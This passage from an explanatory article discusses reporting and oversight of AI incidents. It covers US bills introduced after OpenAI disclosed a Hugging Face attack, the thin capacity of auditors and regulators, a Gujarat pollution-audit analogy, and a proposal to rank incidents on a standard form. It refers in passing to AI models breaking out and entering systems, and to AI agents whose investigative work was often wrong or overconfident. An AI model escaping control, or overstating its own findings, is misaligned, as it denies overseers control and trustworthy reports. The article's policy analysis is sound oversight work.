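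Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, members of the US House introduced two bills. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and let federal officials intervene in an emergency. CNA reported in September that senators were considering another proposal that would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

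### Can a small agency use what it receives?

More reports help little if nobody has time to read them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Mother Jones reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Governments are not much better staffed. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical employees, but its American counterpart has substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues.

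Gujarat's regulator was also overstretched. It oversaw about 20,000 factories and usually only skimmed their audits because it did not believe them. The worst polluters still cut their pollution once auditors began to report honestly, because the regulator could pick out extreme readings and was known to punish the factories responsible. An agency doesn't have to investigate everything if the reports it receives are reliable and easy to rank.

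AI incidents have no single scale like the concentration of particles in smoke. But an agency could rank them if companies reported on a short standard form which systems a model had entered, whether anyone could get hurt, and whether the weakness was still unfixed. If the agency had ten analysts and each case took two of them a week, it would need 20 weeks to investigate 100 cases. Without a ranking, it might not reach the most dangerous case until the last week.
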